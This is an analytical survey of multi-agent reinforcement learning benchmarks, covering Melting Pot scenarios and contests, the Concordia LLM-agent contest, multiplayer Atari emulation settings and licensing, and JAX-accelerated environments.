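Clean Up is a seven-player public goods game. Players earn 1 for each apple they pick, and apples stop growing when the river's pollution passes a threshold. To clean the river, a player has to leave the orchard. Suppose a player gives up 3 apples to clean for a while, and the cleaning grows 14 more, which all seven players share equally. The group gains 11 apples overall, but the cleaner ends up with one fewer. Players can punish those who never clean by firing a beam that removes a player for 50 steps.

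Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), in *Melting Pot 2.0*, describe nine scenarios for this substrate. The table shows five of them.

| Focal / background players | What the background players do | What earns the focal players most |
|---|---|---|
| 3 / 4 | Clean a lot and rarely eat | Eating and never cleaning |
| 4 / 3 | Eat and never clean | Cleaning together, then hurrying back to the orchard |
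| 3 / 4 | Clean for 200 steps, then eat for 200 | Cleaning while the others eat |
| 6 / 1 | Cleans only while at least two others do | Keeping at least two cleaners at work some of the time |
| 2 / 5 | Clean only while enough others do | Getting the others started, then eating |

An agent that always cleans or never cleans would do badly in at least one row, so a good agent has to notice what the others are doing. But in the first and last rows, the best-scoring behaviour is to live off other players' work. Agapiou and colleagues argue that in the first row this is also best for the whole group, because the background players keep the river clean anyway.

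In Commons Harvest, agents share a supply of apples that can run out. An eaten apple grows back with a probability that depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it.

| Apples left nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 0.025 | 40 steps |
| 2 | 0.005 | 200 steps |
| 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 steps |
| 0 | 0 | Never |

A player alone in the orchard has no reason to take the last apple of a patch until the episode is nearly over, but when other players are around, each has a reason to take it before someone else does. In one version, the apples grow in rooms that a single player can defend, and an agent can do well by shutting everyone else out and harvesting slowly. Agapiou and colleagues acknowledge that players could earn just as much in total by taking turns in the room, but that the benchmark's score would not reward this because it ignores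 how the focal players divide the apples.

### Does training for the group's reward help?

Leibo and colleagues trained agents on 21 substrates with the algorithms A3C, V-MPO and OPRE. They also trained a "prosocial" version of each, in which every agent received the group's average reward instead of its own. Each agent trained for a billion steps.

Overall, the prosocial agents did worse in the test scenarios than the selfish ones. In Stag Hunt, which resembles the game with the big and the small target, prosocial agents trained with A3C and OPRE scored about as well in self-play as selfish ones, but close to random play in the scenarios. They had learned only to cooperate, so unfamiliar agents that defected exploited them. Selfish partners also exploited Lerer and Peysakhovich's cooperative *Pong* players. A shared reward also makes learning harder, because an agent that does nothing is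 still rewarded when the others do well.

Clean Up was an exception, and there only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random play. A selfish agent has little reason to visit the river.

The background players, however, earned more on average alongside prosocial agents than alongside selfish ones, except in the chemistry and cooking games, where the prosocial agents had not learned to play properly. Someone who cared mainly about an agent's effect on strangers would therefore reverse the ranking and put prosocial training above selfish training. In Chicken, a game where two defectors do worst of all, prosocial agents greatly raised the background players' average return but made their returns slightly less equal, probably because only some background players found a generous partner.

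### Version 2.0 and the reordered ranking

Agapiou and colleagues expanded the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. They also added roles, so that players in one game can have different observations, actions and preferences. In Allelopathic Harvest, for example, 16 players plant berries that ripen faster when one colour dominates, but half the players prefer red berries and half prefer green.

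They also ran the baselines again, with three training runs for each algorithm and substrate instead of one, and the order changed.

| Place | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | V-MPO | A3C (renamed ACB) |
| 2 | OPRE | V-MPO |
| 3 | A3C | OPRE |

They think A3C rose in the ranking mainly because they added PopArt, a layer that rescales an agent's estimates when rewards vary a lot in size. V-MPO had already used PopArt in 2021. The first ranking may therefore have reflected PopArt more than the algorithms themselves.

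Prosocial agents again did worse overall, but this time they did best in several substrates, including the prisoner's dilemma, two versions of Commons Harvest, and Stag Hunt, where they had failed a year earlier. The general finding has held up twice, but the results for individual games are much less certain. Both experiments used algorithms that were standard several years ago.

Part of the uncertainty comes from the scale. Returns in different games have different ranges, so the researchers rescale them for each scenario, giving 0 to the worst agent and 1 to the best. The worst is usually a random player, and the best is usually an exploiter, here an agent trained directly on the test scenario. This can go wrong in three ways:

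- The exploiter may fail. In a dozen or so scenarios it did no better than random play, which made the other agents' scores look too high.
- The random player may do too well. In some cooking scenarios it beat every trained agent, because it stayed out of the way of competent background cooks while the trained agents got under their feet.
- The random player may do far too badly, as in Coins.

In Coins, two players collect coins of two colours. A player earns 1 for any coin, but if it is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Players average around zero if both take every coin, and earn much more if both take only their own colour. Random play earned a large negative return. Suppose that random play earns −100, a typical selfish agent 0 and the best tested agent 5. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the best agent scores 1, the selfish agent scores 100/105, or 0.95. If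 one agent had learned to cooperate and earned 100, the selfish agent would score 0.5. Agapiou and colleagues watched the agents play and found that none had learned to cooperate, despite their high scores.

### A contest won by recognising teammates

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 public contest built on the suite, with more than 600 participants. Teams submitted a focal population for each of four substrates: Clean Up, Allelopathic Harvest, an eight-player prisoner's dilemma and Territory: Rooms, in which nine players claim walls for income and can knock one another out for the rest of the episode. They could practise on 22 published scenarios. The organisers then tested 23 teams on 51 hidden scenarios, for 80 episodes each, and eight teams beat the best baseline of 2022.

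The organisers wanted to reward agents that reach their goals in ways that also promote the welfare of the group. They scored agents by average focal return, and they chose scenarios in which an agent could do both. But an agent could also score well without promoting anyone else's welfare, as the winning team's agent did.

The winners used no learning. They wrote a separate set of rules for each substrate, and their agents recognised one another by secret signals. According to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, their agents in Territory: Rooms begin with a fixed routine of turning and firing the beam that claims walls. They treat any neighbour that doesn't perform the routine as a stranger and try to knock it out. In one recorded example, two focal agents eliminate the only background player and then share the territory.

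In Clean Up, the winners' agents line up along the west wall. At step 35, the two nearest the water become cleaners and the others start picking apples. The cleaners leave for the orchard once they have seen enough other players in the river. If the background players clean when others do, the focal agents can get them to start cleaning and then go and eat apples.

Another team, rookie, independently planned a similar secret sign for Allelopathic Harvest. A player's colour changes to match the berries it plants, so the team's agents were meant to turn blue, an unpopular colour, and spare one another. The plan failed because the team had mixed up the codes for red and blue and noticed only on the last day. Private conventions lower agents' scores in cross-play in cooperative games, but they helped here because the score counted only the team's own members.

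Teams with high focal returns often left the background players with poor ones, especially when the agents were hand-written. Trivedi and colleagues say they had assumed that learning agents wouldn't exploit the difference between focal and background players, and had not allowed for people programming agents to do so. They also concluded that they should have used several measures of welfare and ranked teams on each substrate separately, since the top two teams excelled in a few substrates and did very badly in others.

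Welfare is defined as the sum of all players' returns, for simplicity. Two alternatives are Rawlsian welfare, which is the return of the worst-off player, and Nash welfare, which is the product of the players' returns. In the prisoner's dilemma table, the match in which one player always exploits the other ranks last under both alternatives, with a value of 0, but above mutual defection under the group average.

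A tester could also measure harm directly by running each scenario twice, once with the focal agents and once with additional background agents in their place, and comparing what the remaining background players earn. If they earn much less alongside the focal agents, those agents are probably gaining at their expense. Interpreting the result still requires judgement, since a background player that strips the orchard ought to earn less when competent agents defend it.

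### What the single score concealed

The contest's average score hid large differences between entries. Among eight entries that the organisers examined closely, the winner was the weakest in the prisoner's dilemma. A low-ranked entry was the strongest in Allelopathic Harvest.

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, went further and estimated each entry's social abilities. The organisers had labelled the 51 scenarios with 16 demands, such as reciprocity and forgiveness. The researchers dropped three demands that duplicated others and six that were not associated with lower scores, which left seven. For each entry, they estimated an ability θⱼ for each demand *j* and a base chance ρ of coping when a demand is absent. The expected score in a scenario is the product of seven factors, one for each demand. The factor is θⱼ if the scenario has demand *j*, and ρ if it doesn't.

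An entry with a base chance of 0.95 and a reciprocity of 0.5 should score 0.95⁷, or about 0.70, in a scenario without any of the seven demands. If the scenario demands only reciprocity, the expected score is 0.95⁶ × 0.5, or about 0.37. Strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in another, because the factors multiply.

Higher-scoring entries had clearly higher base chances, so much of their lead came from scenarios that did not demand these abilities. Some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity, following conventions and dealing with newcomers. The researchers suspect that several leading teams, including some that used learning, had specialised in situations where cooperation brought little benefit.

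The evidence for that suspicion is indirect. Tešić and colleagues acknowledge that a high base chance may reflect general competence. Their model also leaves out the substrate, so an entry that plays the prisoner's dilemma badly could appear to lack reciprocity if the reciprocity label occurs mostly in that game. Some labels apply to only a few scenarios. The model also predicted scores poorly for several entries, which the researchers left out of the comparison. The finding that the ranking did not follow social ability is fairly safe, but the profiles of individual entries are rough.

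### Language-model agents in Concordia

The next contest, in late 2024, moved the idea from pictures to text. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describe five substrates. In these, players

- choose a pub with friends who have different favourites;
- haggle over the price of fruit;
- decide whether to join a strike;
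- negotiate an alliance between two villages under threat;
- play social dilemmas on a reality show.

An agent reads a description of its situation and writes the action it will attempt. The Game Master, a program that also uses a language model, determines what happens next. The contestants wrote the code around the agent's model, such as its memory, prompts and calculations, but every agent had to use the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. This kept richer teams from winning by paying for a better model. Each agent also received a different character with its own memories, so the contestants could not tailor their code to a particular character.

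The organisers tried to design the scenarios so that an agent's own success would also serve the group. They divided possible behaviour into cooperative and uncooperative, and built most scenarios so that an agent could do well only by finding gains for both sides. They also included a few scenarios with uncooperative strangers, to check that agents would not cooperate blindly.

Twenty-five teams submitted agents. The average score was 0.426, where 0 is the lowest score theoretically possible in each scenario and 1 is the highest. Some scenarios demanded persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour, and each of these demands lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 points out of 100. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent.

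The five agents with the highest Elo ratings then played one another in a final, together with the baseline.

| Agent | Elo and place in the first round, among 26 | Elo and place in the final, among 6 |
|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1588 (1st) | 1433 (6th) |
| fluffyagent | 1577 (2nd) | 1538 (2nd) |
| SSCT_super_agent | 1566 (3rd) | 1476 (4th) |
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 (4th) | 1561 (1st) |
| hgyun_loss_aversion | 1562 (5th) | 1533 (3rd) |
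| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 (16th) | 1459 (5th) |

The agent that led the first round, where the organisers had written the co-players, came last in the final, behind the baseline. The first-round ranking was uncertain. The top five were within 26 points of one another, which gives the first only a 54% chance of beating the fifth, and four other ranking methods put the eventual winner anywhere from second to thirteenth in that round. But the drop also suggests that success with one set of unfamiliar co-players may not carry over to another.

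Several contestants reported that their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios than in the test. Smith and colleagues say this may be a sign of overfitting, and add that the model, Gemma 2, sometimes produced meaningless output. Gemma 2 was a small model at the time of the contest, and newer ones have long since surpassed it. The average score of 0.426 is therefore little evidence of what today's agents can do, and the contest is more useful for its design.

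### Whose strangers, and which scale?

Background agents reflect their designers' assumptions about how unfamiliar players behave. The designer decides which habits to reward, and quality control removes agents that turn out differently. For the version of Commons Harvest with rooms, Agapiou and colleagues wrote the scenarios on the assumption that shutting others out is the best solution. The 51 hidden scenarios of the 2023 contest came from the same process as the 22 public ones and were more similar to them than the organisers expected, so hiding them gave limited protection against teams that tuned their agents to a particular type of unfamiliar player.

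The Concordia contest pitted its finalists against each other, which brought in strangers that the organisers did not design. Such matches can't replace tests with designed strangers, because all the finalists had practised on the same scenarios and because it is harder to tell why an agent does badly against another team's entry. Leibo and colleagues want agents that can deal with people as well, but the strangers in all of these tests are programs.

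Each way of setting the scale also has a drawback. If the worst and best tested agents define 0 and 1, adding a new agent can change every agent's score. The 2023 contest fixed the scale using the published 2022 baselines, but the meaning of a score above 1 then depended on how good those baselines were. The Concordia contest used theoretical limits, which don't change, but an agent may be unable to reach the upper limit with the partners it gets. Raw returns have none of these problems within a single game, so papers should report them alongside the rescaled scores.

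Some papers don't test agents with strangers. *CoDreamer* (Toledo and Prorok, 2024) trained agents that send messages to one another, both to predict what will happen in the game and to choose their actions. Toledo and Prorok used four Melting Pot substrates, added all the players' rewards into one shared reward, and trained and tested on the original games without the scenarios. After 500,000 steps, their agents clearly beat IPPO. They state that they were studying cooperation within a team rather than with strangers.

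Their choice is reasonable for that purpose, but a shared reward turns a mixed-sum game into a cooperative one. Their results therefore can't be compared with scenario scores, even though both are called Melting Pot results. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) trains agents on substrates such as Stag Hunt and Clean Up and tests them separately in scenarios with pre-trained teammates.

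The 2021 baselines show what researchers can miss without the second stage. The prosocial agents in Stag Hunt had also trained on a shared reward, and no one could have predicted from their self-play scores that their performance would collapse with unfamiliar co-players. Agents that exchange messages could be more fragile still, because they may depend on partners who send them. Toledo and Prorok could have tested this by pairing their agents with a few co-players that send no messages.

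## What do retro games offer, and what do they cost?

Melting Pot's designers chose the maps, the rewards and the behavior of the unfamiliar co-players, and the winners of the 2023 contest found ways around the designers' intentions. When researchers use a retro game, an old commercial game run in an emulator, the company that developed it has already made most of these decisions. That company wanted to sell the game to people and had no learning algorithm in mind.

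### The case for old games

Castro argues that Atari still meets his four criteria for a benchmark: researchers understand it well, its environments are diverse, it avoids experimenter bias, and others can extend it.

Familiarity matters because reviewers have to judge whether a result is impressive, and more of them know video games than know, say, how to steer a balloon through the stratosphere, another task on which researchers test agents. The suite's roughly 60 games are diverse in difficulty, in how often they give rewards and in how much happens on the screen. Professional designers made them for people to enjoy, which guards against bias. Researchers who write a game to test one ability may, by contrast, write a reward that agents can earn without having the ability. For the same reason, Castro would rather extend a known suite than build a new one for each question. He lists these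 extensions of Atari:

- continuous joystick movements in place of fixed positions;
- masks that hide part of the screen;
- lists of the objects on the screen, as an alternative to the picture;
- the multiplayer support by Terry and colleagues;
- MinAtar, a set of miniature games that train much faster, and a later version of it optimised for speed;
- an emulator that runs on graphics processors;
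- subsets of five and ten games that predict an algorithm's score on the whole suite.

Castro concedes that the suite may no longer be useful if the only goal is to play Atari well. But he thinks researchers should use it to find out why an algorithm works, and a game that agents have mastered can still serve that purpose.

Retro games also take little compute to run. Li and colleagues compared their fighting games with three other platforms. The last column of the table uses the speed of each to show how long one copy would take to run 100 million frames.

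| Platform | Frames per second | Memory (MB) | Time for 100 million frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplayer Atari, through PettingZoo | 6,268 | 32 | 4.4 hours |
| FightLadder | 1,936 | 195 | 14 hours |
| DMLab2D, a DeepMind engine for two-dimensional games | 1,144 | 47 | 24 hours |
| SMACv2 | 147 | 877 | 7.9 days |

The ratios matter more than the hours because a frame covers different amounts of play in different games, and laboratories run many copies at once. Atari ran 43 times as fast as SMACv2 and used about 4% as much memory. Li and colleagues accept a lower speed than Atari's in return for more complex games.

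### How much experimenter bias comes back?

Multiplayer Atari games are not entirely free of experimenter bias, although Delfosse and colleagues go further than Castro and call Atari inherently free of it. Terry and colleagues wrote part of the reward in six of their 24 games (four with a stalling penalty and the two modes of *Entombed*), and they left out other games, such as *Hangman*, where one side can always win. These changes are small compared with designing a game from scratch, because the movement, the collisions and most of the scoring still come from the cartridge. But the researchers made them with learning agents in mind, and using old games was supposed to avoid such choices.

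FightLadder makes extensive repairs of this kind to both the reward and the controls. A fighting game's natural reward is 1 for winning a round and −1 for losing it, but Li and colleagues found that standard algorithms couldn't learn well from such a rare signal. They instead trained agents on a weighted sum of damage dealt and damage taken, with a bonus for winning. They also replaced the console's 12 buttons with a list of useful moves, and added special moves that an agent can perform with a single action but a human player must enter as an exact sequence of buttons.

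The reward weights can turn a fighting game into a mixed-sum game during training, even though the final score counts only wins. Suppose an agent earns 2 for each point of damage it deals and loses 1 for each point it takes. If both fighters land a blow worth 10 points, each earns 20 − 10 = 10, so both can gain by trading blows. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the weights affect how aggressively an agent fights. Two laboratories with different weights could therefore report different fighting styles and attribute them to their algorithms. The list of special moves seems to have mattered less, since it did not significantly raise the win rate against the built-in characters.

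The choice of old games can bias a suite even if outsiders made every game in it. Castro shows that the ranking of two algorithms can change with the choice of games. *AtariBench* takes 20 games from more than 100. It requires games to involve motion, which excludes board and card games, and to be clear to a person who has read the rules and watched 30 seconds of play. It also avoids close variants of the same game. These rules are reasonable for testing how models perceive movement, but 11 of the 20 games are shooters.

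### One screen for all the players

The emulator gives both players the same picture, so most of these games can't test whether agents share information, bluff or work out what a rival has seen.

The invisible tanks in *Combat* are the clearest exception. A player who pushes the joystick forward for a second knows roughly how far their own tank has driven, while the opponent sees an empty field. An agent can use this knowledge only if it remembers its own actions. The agents that Terry and colleagues trained received only the last four images, which cover about a quarter of a second, and no record of their own moves, so both players' networks had the same information even in the modes with invisible tanks. The game can test private information, but only with agents that remember their own moves, which the usual ones do not.

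The fake walls in *Maze Craze* give players less privacy because they appear on the shared screen, where an opponent who sees one go up can know that it is fake.

Like some modes of *Maze Craze*, *Entombed* hides things from both players. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* lists its cooperative mode among partially observable tasks because the maze scrolls and the players see only part of it. Power-ups appear on either side of the maze and let players break walls on both sides symmetrically, so the best teams take opposite sides. This requires coordination, but neither player has to tell the other anything. By the standard that Ellis and colleagues applied to *StarCraft* battles, the game's partial observability isn't meaningful.

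Researchers can create private information by masking the picture differently for each player. PettingZoo's Cooperative Pong, which isn't an Atari game, does something similar by showing each paddle only its half of the court. In an Atari game, researchers would have to decide what to hide, and nobody designed the game to be playable that way.

Players who share a screen can have different information even without a mask. *FootsiesGym* (McDonald, Tsang and Kerr, 2026) adapts an open-source fighting game in which a player charges a special attack by holding down a button. It tells each agent how charged its own attack is, but not its opponent's, because people playing with separate controllers would also know only their own. Few Atari experiments include such information about an agent's own controls.

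### Two or four players, and rules in machine code

The console's hardware limits the number of players. The Atari 2600 had two controller ports, each of which took one joystick or a pair of paddles, so only paddle games, such as *Warlords*, could have four players. Melting Pot has games for seven or 16 players, and no emulator setting can make an Atari game support that many.

The rules are also hard to change, because the ROM contains machine code without readable names for anything in the game. Researchers can overwrite values in the console's memory while the game runs, as the earlier tool HackAtari does. HackAtari can remove the monkeys in *Kangaroo* this way, but not the ladders, because the game doesn't keep the ladders' positions in that memory.

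Delfosse and colleagues got round this by rewriting the games, which let them move the ladders. The rewriting took a lot of work and covers 45 games rather than the usual 57. They had one language model compile each game's rules from manuals and documentation, and another compare those rules with the new code. People then checked the differences by playing the original. In *Frostbite*, where the player builds an igloo from ice blocks, reversing the direction of the ice normally takes away a block, and the check revealed that this stops once the igloo is finished. They warn that small differences may remain, and that an altered rule can also change what counts as good play, which makes scores hard to compare.

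The cartridges' built-in game modes are an easier source of variety. Two-player *Space Invaders* has five on-or-off options, which give 32 versions. Researchers could train agents on half of them and test on the rest, using only variants that the original designers wrote. Few of the other cartridges have modes that combine this freely, and modes can't add a player or a new map.

### Settings that change the game

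Two laboratories can run the same ROM and still give agents different tasks, because their emulator settings can differ. One such setting is frame skip, the number of frames for which the emulator repeats each action before the agent chooses again. At 60 frames a second, a skip of 4 allows 15 decisions a second, and a skip of 5 allows 12. Bellemare and colleagues used 5, and most researchers have used 4 since DQN. Castro found that this setting had a big effect on DQN's scores.

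Frame skipping also affects which moves an agent is likely to discover. In FootsiesGym, one special attack requires an agent to hold the attack button for 60 frames and then release it while moving forward or back. Three of the six possible actions hold the button, and two release it with the required movement. With a skip of 4, the agent needs 15 holding actions in a row, so a random player succeeds with a probability of (1/2)¹⁵ × 1/3, or about 0.001%. With a skip of 10, it needs only six holding actions, and the probability rises to about 0.5%, roughly 500 times as high.

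The delay between choosing an action and carrying it out also affects how agents play. When McDonald and colleagues removed the delay, agents could respond perfectly to every attack, and play became purely reactive. Longer delays forced agents to predict their opponent, and very long ones made play almost random. They chose eight frames as the default. Sticky actions delay an Atari agent's move by only a third of a frame on average, so a duel such as *Boxing* may reward an agent for reacting faster than any person could.

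Other settings are easier to overlook:

| Setting | What researchers may choose | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of a life | Whether it ends the training episode | How much an agent values points it could earn after losing a life |
| Action set | All 18 actions, or only those that do something in the game | How often random exploration finds a useful move |
| Colour averaging | Whether the emulator blends successive frames | Whether flickering objects disappear from the picture |
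| Pausing | Whether the game waits while the agent decides | Whether slow decisions cost anything |

According to Castro, two popular libraries by default end a training episode when a player loses a life, and two others do not. In multiplayer games, this setting can change how players should treat each other. In two-player *Space Invaders*, for example, the players share three lives. If the training episode ends when either player loses one, neither can earn any more reward in it, so protecting a partner becomes more valuable.

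Defaults also change over time. The Farama Foundation's release notes show that colour averaging was on by default in early versions of the single-player emulator, off from June 2015, on again from October 2015 and off again from December 2017. In February 2022, the frame skip for games labelled "v5" changed from 5 to 4, and their action set changed from the full one to the smaller one, but the label stayed the same. A paper that gives only the game's name therefore doesn't give enough detail to repeat the experiment.

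Pausing has become more important because large models are slow to act. In AtariBench, the game stops while the model chooses an action. In a match between two models, the same rule would hide any difference in their speed and make a game of reflexes more like a board game.

### Fast versions leave out the second player

The speed table supports the case for Atari, but the multiplayer version runs only about as fast as the original emulator did in 2012, when Bellemare and colleagues reported 6,000 frames a second. Single-player versions have since become far faster.

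| Version | Highest speed, or usual minimum | Use for two players |
|---|---|---|
| ALE-VectorEnv, part of the main emulator | Up to 360,000 steps a second | The release notes list no multiplayer mode |
| EnvPool | Up to 280,000 steps a second | No longer maintained |
| CuLE, a graphics-processor emulator | Not measured | Delfosse and colleagues could not get it to run |
| JAXtari | At least 1 million steps a second | Accepts one action per step |

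The speeds come from Delfosse and colleagues, who ran JAXtari on one graphics processor and the first two versions on a server with 128 processor cores. Each step usually covers four frames, so their figure for EnvPool roughly matches the 1 million frames a second that *Octax* (2025) reports for high-end hardware. In JAXtari's *Pong* and *Tennis*, the computer controls the opponent, so even these games have only one learning player.

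Simulation speed matters more for competitive training than for single-player work, because methods such as league training need many more steps. The left-side league in FightLadder trained for 647 million steps. At four frames a step, one copy of the multiplayer Atari emulator would need nearly five days to simulate that many, while JAXtari would need about 11 minutes. Since JAXtari is open source, someone could probably replace its computer-controlled paddle with a second agent, which may be easier than speeding up the multiplayer emulator.

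### Who may copy the games?

Most retro games are still under copyright. Gym, the library through which most researchers used Atari games, once came with the ROMs. According to the Farama Foundation's *v0.21.0 Release Notes*, it stopped distributing them, and PyPI's *Automated installation of Atari ROMs for Gym/ALE-Py* attributes the change to "a legal issue" without further detail. Researchers then used AutoROM, which downloads the ROMs from websites that host them. According to the Farama Foundation, anyone who installed the games this way confirmed that they owned a licence to them and agreed not to distribute them.

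In May 2024 the Farama Foundation started including the ROMs in the single-player emulator again, and PyPI's *ale py* still lists this as a feature. The foundation said it wanted to simplify installation, and its notes mention no agreement with the rights holders. According to PyPI, the multiplayer emulator still relies on AutoROM and will eventually be replaced by the main emulator.

Games for other consoles are harder to obtain. Stable-Retro, which runs games for several of them, comes with only ten ROMs, mostly demonstrations and small independent titles (Farama Foundation, *Included Roms*). Researchers who want to run *Street Fighter II* have to supply their own copy. McDonald and colleagues argue that this raises legal questions and makes results harder to reproduce, since a game may exist in several editions. The single-player Atari emulator deals with multiple editions by checking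 a digital fingerprint of each supported file.

Rewriting a game avoids copying its ROM, but some licensing questions about its graphics remain. JAXtari doesn't distribute the original images, and users without a licence can play with coloured rectangles instead. This keeps the rules the same but changes the test for agents that learn from images.

### What pretrained models already know

Castro counts familiarity as an advantage, but a game that reviewers know is probably also covered in a pretrained model's training data, since people have been publishing guides and recordings of these games for decades. A network that starts from random weights has to learn that a ladder leads upwards, while a model trained on text and images may have that information before the first frame. The pretrained model's score then mixes prior knowledge with whatever it learns during play.

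*Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) shows how large this head start can be. It tested GPT-4o, a model now long out of date, on seven Atari games in which rewards are rare. The model received four frames and a list of actions to choose from, with no training on the games. In *Freeway*, *Gravitar* and *Solaris* it roughly matched or beat Rainbow agents that had trained for hundreds of thousands of steps. This doesn't show that it remembered the games, since it might have done well in *Freeway*, for example, just by knowing that a chicken at the bottom of a road should go up. In other games it often had a sensible plan but could not carry it out.

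Knowing about a game is also not enough to play it well. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang and Griffiths, 2025) tested leading models of the time on ten popular games from the 1990s, and the models rarely got past the beginning. Slow responses were a major cause, so the benchmark added a version that pauses while the model responds. AtariBench also pauses, and it explains the rules in the prompt, yet the general-purpose models it tested still trailed agents trained on a single game. Newer models have since replaced them, but the gap suggests that old guides and videos had not taught the tested models precise timing.

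*lmgame-Bench* (2025) tested for prior knowledge directly by giving models shuffled pictures from the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* and asking them to put the pictures in order. Only a few models did moderately well, and their success did not correlate with their ranking in the game. This is some evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on memorised levels. But the test deliberately ignored general knowledge that could help a player just as much, such as the fact that a brick with a question mark may contain a mushroom.

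Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TextAtari*, designed a way to separate several kinds of knowledge. Their program turns the console's memory into sentences and gives them to a language model under four conditions:

- The basic version has a short description of the game and its goals, then the current situation.
- In the obscured version, words such as "ghost" and "paddle" become "item".
- The manual version adds a summary of the printed instructions.
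- The reference version adds a record of a trained agent playing well.

Comparing the first two should show how much a model relies on familiar words, but the obscured version keeps the description at the top, so the model can still work out which game it is playing. A stricter test would disguise the description too, or change a rule so that remembered advice becomes wrong. JAXtari makes such changes easy, though only for one player. For example, it can make the ball in *Breakout* drift to one side.

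Researchers agree less about whether prior knowledge is a flaw. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (2025) argues for new games, because old ones may not require a model to work out anything for itself. *AI GameStore* (2026) proposes testing models on the whole range of games that people have made for one another, with the same amount of play for machines and typical human players. People also bring prior knowledge to games, so the second approach is fair for measuring how well a model plays human games. It is less useful for comparing how fast algorithms learn, unless researchers also publish the score before any practice and subtract it from the final score.

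In a multiplayer game, two models that have read the same guides may know the same openings, or have the same idea of who should take which side of the maze in *Entombed*. They could then cooperate well without having learned anything about each other. Pairing each model with an agent that learned the game from scratch would help reveal this, if that agent plays well enough to be a useful partner.

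## What do purpose-built environments offer, and what do they cost?

Researchers write or adapt purpose-built environments to test specific abilities. Examples include Littman's toy soccer, Clean Up and the redesigned Overcooked kitchens. The designers decide how many can play, what each player sees and what earns a reward, most of which an Atari cartridge fixes in advance. They can also write the program so that thousands of games run at once.

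### Rules as settings

*JaxMARL* (Rutherford, Ellis et al., 2023) describes a suite called STORM, in which players collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins on an 8×8 grid. When one player fires a beam at another and both hold coins, each player's coins determine its chance of cooperating. A player with one cooperate coin and three defect coins, for example, cooperates 25% of the time. A payoff table then determines the rewards, so researchers can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a purely competitive game by replacing only the table.

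STORM is modelled on Melting Pot games in which the coins always lie in the same places, but it adds randomness by moving the coins between episodes.

Hidden information is just as easy to add. *BluffJAX* (Reddi, Peters and D'Eramo, 2026) presents ten card and social games in which players conceal something from one another. In Bluff, players may lie about the cards they discard. In Kemps, which four, six or eight can play, partners try to collect a matching hand and tell each other about it without the opposing team noticing. Researchers can make several of the games harder by changing a few parameters.

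Many newer environments also use procedural generation, in which a program builds a new map for each episode from the designer's rules. Replaying a fixed list of actions, which won many of the old *StarCraft* battles, then usually fails because the terrain has changed. Testers can also hold some maps back so that agents can't memorise them. But maps differ in difficulty, so a reliable test needs many of them, and they vary only in ways the designer thought of.

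### Thousands of games on one chip

Most training programs run the game on the CPU and the neural network on the GPU, so they have to copy observations and actions between the two after every step. Rutherford and colleagues rewrote popular multi-agent environments in JAX, a Python library that compiles numerical code for GPUs. The game then runs on the same chip as the network, which removes the copying, and JAX compiles the whole loop of playing and learning into one program. JAX's vmap function applies code written for one game to thousands at once.

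The table shows how many steps per second the original programs and the JAX versions run when agents move at random. In the *StarCraft* rows, the original is SMAC, which has to run all of *StarCraft II*, and the JAX version is SMAX, a simplified imitation in which units are discs on a flat surface.

| Game | Original, one copy | JAX, one copy | JAX, 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPE, one scenario | 83,000 | 5,500 | 40 million |
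| Hanabi | 2,100 | 1,400 | 5 million |
| Overcooked | 1,900 | 3,600 | 17 million |
| *StarCraft*, 5 units against 5 | 83 | 540 | 2.7 million |
| *StarCraft*, 27 units against 30 | 27 | 150 | 190,000 |

A single copy of the JAX version of MPE is 15 times slower than the original, so the speed gain comes from running many copies together. The gain in the table is larger than a laboratory would see, because it would also run several copies of the original on different processor cores. Complete training runs give a fairer comparison. Rutherford and colleagues trained agents in MPE about 14 times as fast as with existing libraries, and in SMAX up to 31 times as fast as in SMAC.

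The reported speed-up of 12,500 times applies only when a researcher trains many agents in parallel and divides the total time by the number of agents. In a similar test with QMIX, 1,024 parallel training runs took 198 seconds, while a single run with an older library took an hour and ten minutes. The parallel runs averaged about a fifth of a second each, though no single run finished that quickly. But a researcher who needs many runs, for a cross-play matrix or for reliable averages, can get them in little more time than one run takes.

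Compiled JAX code needs arrays of fixed size, so the number of agents can't change during an episode, and dead players must formally stay in the game. Algorithms that store past steps and learn from them again are also poorly suited to this setup because the stored steps fill the chip's memory. In SMAX, a run took ten minutes with PPO and an hour with Q-learning. This difference in speed may lead researchers to choose PPO even for problems where another method would be better.

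Environments can also run fast without a graphics processor. In *PufferLib 2.0*, Suarez (2025) reports 12 environments written in C that each run at least a million steps a second on one core of an ordinary processor. He argues that only some games, such as those with heavy physics, make sense on a graphics processor, and that C programs are much easier to write. Volunteers wrote about half of the code for his environments, and many of them had never worked on reinforcement learning.

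### Worlds with roles, and worlds with crowds

Fast simulators also make longer and more complicated games practical. In Craftax, a single player explores nine floors of a generated world, gathers materials, makes tools and fights. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) extends the game to several agents. A training run of 250 million steps with four agents took 57 minutes on one GPU.

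A single person can finish Craftax, so extra players might add nothing. Craftax-Coop therefore gives three agents different jobs. Only the Forager can collect food and water, only the Miner can make pickaxes, and only the Warrior can make the better swords. A Warrior who wants a diamond sword has to request the diamond from the Miner. The designers wrote the need for teamwork into the rules instead of hoping to find it in a game made for other purposes. The idle-partner check would show how much of the reward a player can still collect alone.

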